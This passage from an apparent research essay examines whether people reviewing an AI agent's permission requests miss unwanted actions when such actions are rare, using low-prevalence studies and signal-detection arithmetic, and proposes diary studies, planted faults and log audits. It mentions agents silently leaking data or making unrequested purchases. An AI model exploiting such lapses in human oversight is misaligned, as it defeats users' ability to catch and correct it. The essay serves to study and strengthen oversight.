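People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) ran a similar experiment in which 20 adults looked for a tool among toys, birds and other objects. Half the adults could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

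| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The second group missed 27% of the rarest targets before making corrections, so people had often seen the tool and answered too quickly. Someone who clicks "Allow" out of habit may also realise the mistake a second later. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action, which might prevent some of these mistakes.

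Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per picture on average. The researchers doubted that quick answers would explain missed tumours, because radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. But in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) later found that radiologists also missed more cancers when cancers were rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists who had agreed to take part. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

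This evidence is unusually useful because it compares detection of the same faults in real work and in a laboratory. By the formulas given earlier, c was about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were less ready to report a problem at work. Their d′ was also lower in the clinic (1.4 compared with 1.8). The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation doesn't explain the gap, since the radiologists should have tried harder when they thought the patients were real.

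Airport screeners show a similar pattern. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which screeners examined five sets of bags. They found a larger share of the banned objects in the fourth set, where such objects were common, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where the objects were rare again.

People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target if it rarely appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, someone who often refuses an AI agent's unrequested purchases could still miss its one request to share a medical record.

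*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (Hedges' g of 1.80, 95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), but their sensitivity did not reliably change (0.13, −0.11 to 0.37). The true increase in reluctance may be smaller, because small studies tended to find larger effects and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

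The effect doesn't appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

### Does rarity affect people who review agents?

None of the agent experiments described so far varied the share of unwanted actions while keeping everything else the same. Hossain and colleagues call for studies that do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a suitable design, although it used an AI model as the reviewer. The model checked financial briefs that contained either no fault or one planted wrong figure. The researchers could set the share of faulty briefs, tell the model that share, and count how many figures it looked up. The same experiment with people would show whether they check less, or only object less, when faults are rare.

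Unlike visual search, reviewing an agent's actions partly involves deciding where to draw the line between acceptable and excessive, which could reverse the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without being told whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people started to include milder cases in it. A user who rarely sees serious overreach might likewise start objecting to minor unrequested actions.

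Feedback seems to determine which of these happens. In visual search, the shift towards "no target" was larger when people learned after every answer whether it was correct, because most of this feedback confirmed that nothing was there. A user who approves a request and sees the task finish normally gets similar feedback, even if the agent has silently leaked data. I therefore expect users to notice a smaller share of unwanted actions when such actions are rare, but the size of the drop is unknown.

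### What happens when only two requests in 1,000 are bad

Suppose a user refuses 76% of bad requests and 14% of good ones, roughly the rates in Hossain and colleagues' study. The usefulness of their refusals depends heavily on how many requests are bad:

| Out of 1,000 requests | 500 are bad | 2 are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests refused | 380 | about 1.5 |
| Good requests refused | 70 | about 140 |
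| Share of refusals that are justified | 84% | 1% |

The user is equally good at telling bad requests from good ones in both columns, but in the second they stop the agent needlessly more than 90 times for every bad request they catch. They would soon learn that their suspicions are nearly always wrong, and a sensible person would then refuse less often.

How much less depends on what a mistake costs. With the d′ of about 1.79 that these rates imply, signal detection theory gives the threshold that minimises the total cost of mistakes. The user should refuse when the evidence for a bad request, expressed as a likelihood ratio, exceeds this value:

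(good requests ÷ bad requests) × (cost of a needless refusal ÷ cost of a missed bad request)

With two bad requests in 1,000, the best policies are:

| Cost of missing a bad request, compared with a needless refusal | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.5% | almost none |
| 100 times as high | 50% | 3.6% (36 requests) |
| 1,000 times as high | 90% | 31% (306 requests) |

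If missing a bad request is 100 times as harmful as needlessly refusing a good one, the user does best with a threshold that catches only half of the bad requests. Keeping the laboratory threshold would make sense only if a miss were about 360 times as harmful. Detection can therefore fall without the user becoming careless, though users can also misjudge how rare or harmful bad requests are.

The calculation assumes that the user keeps reading just as carefully, which is unlikely. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 33 seconds per decision. At that pace, a user would need more than nine hours to review 1,000 requests and would catch one or two bad ones. If they skimmed instead and their d′ fell to 1.26, as with the bare prompt, they would catch only about 30% of bad requests and still refuse 3.6% of good ones.

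Attention may also drift even when people aren't trying to save time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

The rate of two bad requests in 1,000 is invented, and the true rate will differ between agents and tasks. But if bad requests are rare, Claude Code's 93% approval rate implies that its users refuse at most about 7% of good requests, half the laboratory figure used here.

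### Other differences from everyday use

Rarity is only one of the differences between experiments and ordinary use, and some of the others make laboratory rates too low:

| In most experiments | The laboratory detection rate is probably |
|---|---|
| Checking is the participant's job | Too high |
| Unwanted actions are common | Too high |
| Sessions are short | Too high |
| Nothing real is at stake | Too low |
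| The task belongs to someone else | Too low for faults that only the user would recognise |
| The agent and interface are unfamiliar | Too high or too low |
| Researchers choose the faults | Too high or too low |
| Researchers control the feedback | Too high or too low |

Laboratory participants who are asked to judge an agent's requests have little else to do, while everyday users may be distracted. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Short sessions also leave little time for attention to decline (the vigilance decrement) or for trust in the agent to build up. Yan's study took participants about 11 minutes on average.

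Real stakes should make people more careful. Yan's participants received $10 and risked none of their own money. But higher stakes may not make up for the rarity of unwanted actions. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets, but rarity had more influence than reward when the two conflicted.

People also know things about their own lives that researchers can't put in a study's instructions. In the aquarium task used by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the instructions gave the children's ages but not where the family lived. A real parent would know whether they qualified for the residents' price, and might notice the mistake immediately. Real users can also recognise a wrong surname or a hotel they disliked last year. This knowledge helps only if the interface shows the relevant detail, and it helps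 less with work that people delegate because they don't understand it.

The habit of answering quickly works against this advantage. Fleck and Mitroff's participants had been answering about a quarter of a second faster before they missed a rare target than before they found one. People get far more practice at answering quickly from everyday prompts than from experiments, few of which last long enough for such habits to form.

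None of the participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study had used Magentic-UI before, so they had to learn where to look. A daily user would know what a normal run looks like, which could make unwanted actions easier to notice, but might also have stopped checking.

The choice of faults can matter more than any of this. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding tasks, detection rates ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the fault. Researchers can reduce this problem by using faults from real work, including some that people originally missed. Evans and colleagues, for example, included mammograms that a radiologist had once judged normal but that showed a visible cancer in hindsight.

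Feedback can raise or lower detection rates. Telling people about a fault they missed may make them more careful, as it seemed to in the coding study, but repeatedly confirming that they were right to approve may make them less careful.

These differences affect the detection of different faults, so they don't simply cancel out. Everyday users may be better than study participants at spotting a wrong date or an unwanted purchase, but worse at spotting a file that contains forbidden data. A single correction to laboratory rates would hide this variation.

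### Diaries and long-term studies

In a diary study, people record each unwanted action they notice, how they found it and how long it took. This could show which unwanted actions people notice only days later. It can't give a detection rate, because people can't record what they missed. They may also not realise that they have stopped checking, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews. Keeping a diary may itself remind them to check.

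Yan calls for longer studies of real use. Researchers could follow the same people for months and record how quickly they answer prompts, how often they open the evidence and how often they refuse. A fall in refusals could mean that users had become less careful, but it could also mean that the agent had improved or that users had learned to give clearer instructions. People who stopped using the agent after a serious failure would also drop out of the study, leaving a more trusting group.

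### Planting harmless faults in real work

Researchers can measure detection directly by adding known faults to people's normal work, as Evans and colleagues did with radiologists. An ethics board approved the study, and the radiologists gave written consent without knowing when the test cases would appear. The researchers invented the patients' names and birth dates and kept the results out of the official records. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report, they were told that the case was a test. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case beforehand.

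If a test has an agent ask to send a calendar to an outside address, the user should learn that it was a test as soon as they refuse. Otherwise, they might waste an afternoon investigating a leak that never happened. The test must not involve messages to real colleagues or customers, because they have not consented.

Freely given consent is harder to obtain at work. Airport screeners already receive planted threat images. Those whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. An employee may not feel able to refuse a similar test of how they supervise an agent, especially if their manager can see the results.

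Planting targets can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students found more of the real targets when the researchers added extra ones with feedback. In a later experiment, the benefit was largest for targets that resembled the planted ones. Withholding feedback may not prevent this effect, because the planted targets seemed to improve detection by making people expect more targets.

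Researchers therefore need to plant faults rarely, which requires a large study. Estimating a detection rate of around 50% to within five percentage points takes about 384 planted faults, even if every decision is independent. At two faults per 1,000 requests, that means 192,000 requests, or nearly 1,000 for each of 200 people. Evans and colleagues added their cases slowly enough that cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%.

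### Auditing logged runs afterwards

An audit uses faults that agents actually made. Researchers take a sample of past runs, ask independent reviewers to find the unwanted actions, and check which ones the user refused or corrected at the time. The sample must include runs that nobody complained about. The 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* help explain accidents, but they can't provide a detection rate because they leave out nearly all uneventful runs. The beamline audit covered complete sessions but counted only errors that somebody had caught.

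Random sampling takes a lot of reviewers' time when unwanted actions are rare. If two actions in 1,000 are unwanted, reviewers would have to examine 10,000 actions to find about 20. At 33 seconds each, this would take about 92 hours. Software could pick out suspicious actions, but the researchers would still need to review a random sample of the rest to estimate how many unwanted actions it missed.

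Adding reviewers may not solve the problem, because faults are rare for them too. In one condition of *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), where 10% of images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets. Combining several people's answers did not reduce the miss rate, because most people made the same mistake. Mixing known faults into the material reviewers check would at least show how many they overlook.

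Auditors also lack the user's personal knowledge. Evans and colleagues could confirm cancers with biopsies, but no test can show whether someone wanted travel insurance. Researchers would have to ask the user, whose answer may change once they know what the agent did.

The logs may contain private emails, medical details and information about people who never agreed to take part in the study. Removing these details protects privacy but can also remove evidence that an action was wrong. If auditors find that an agent exposed someone's data, they should tell the user promptly, even though the warning will probably change how that person checks the agent for the rest of the study.
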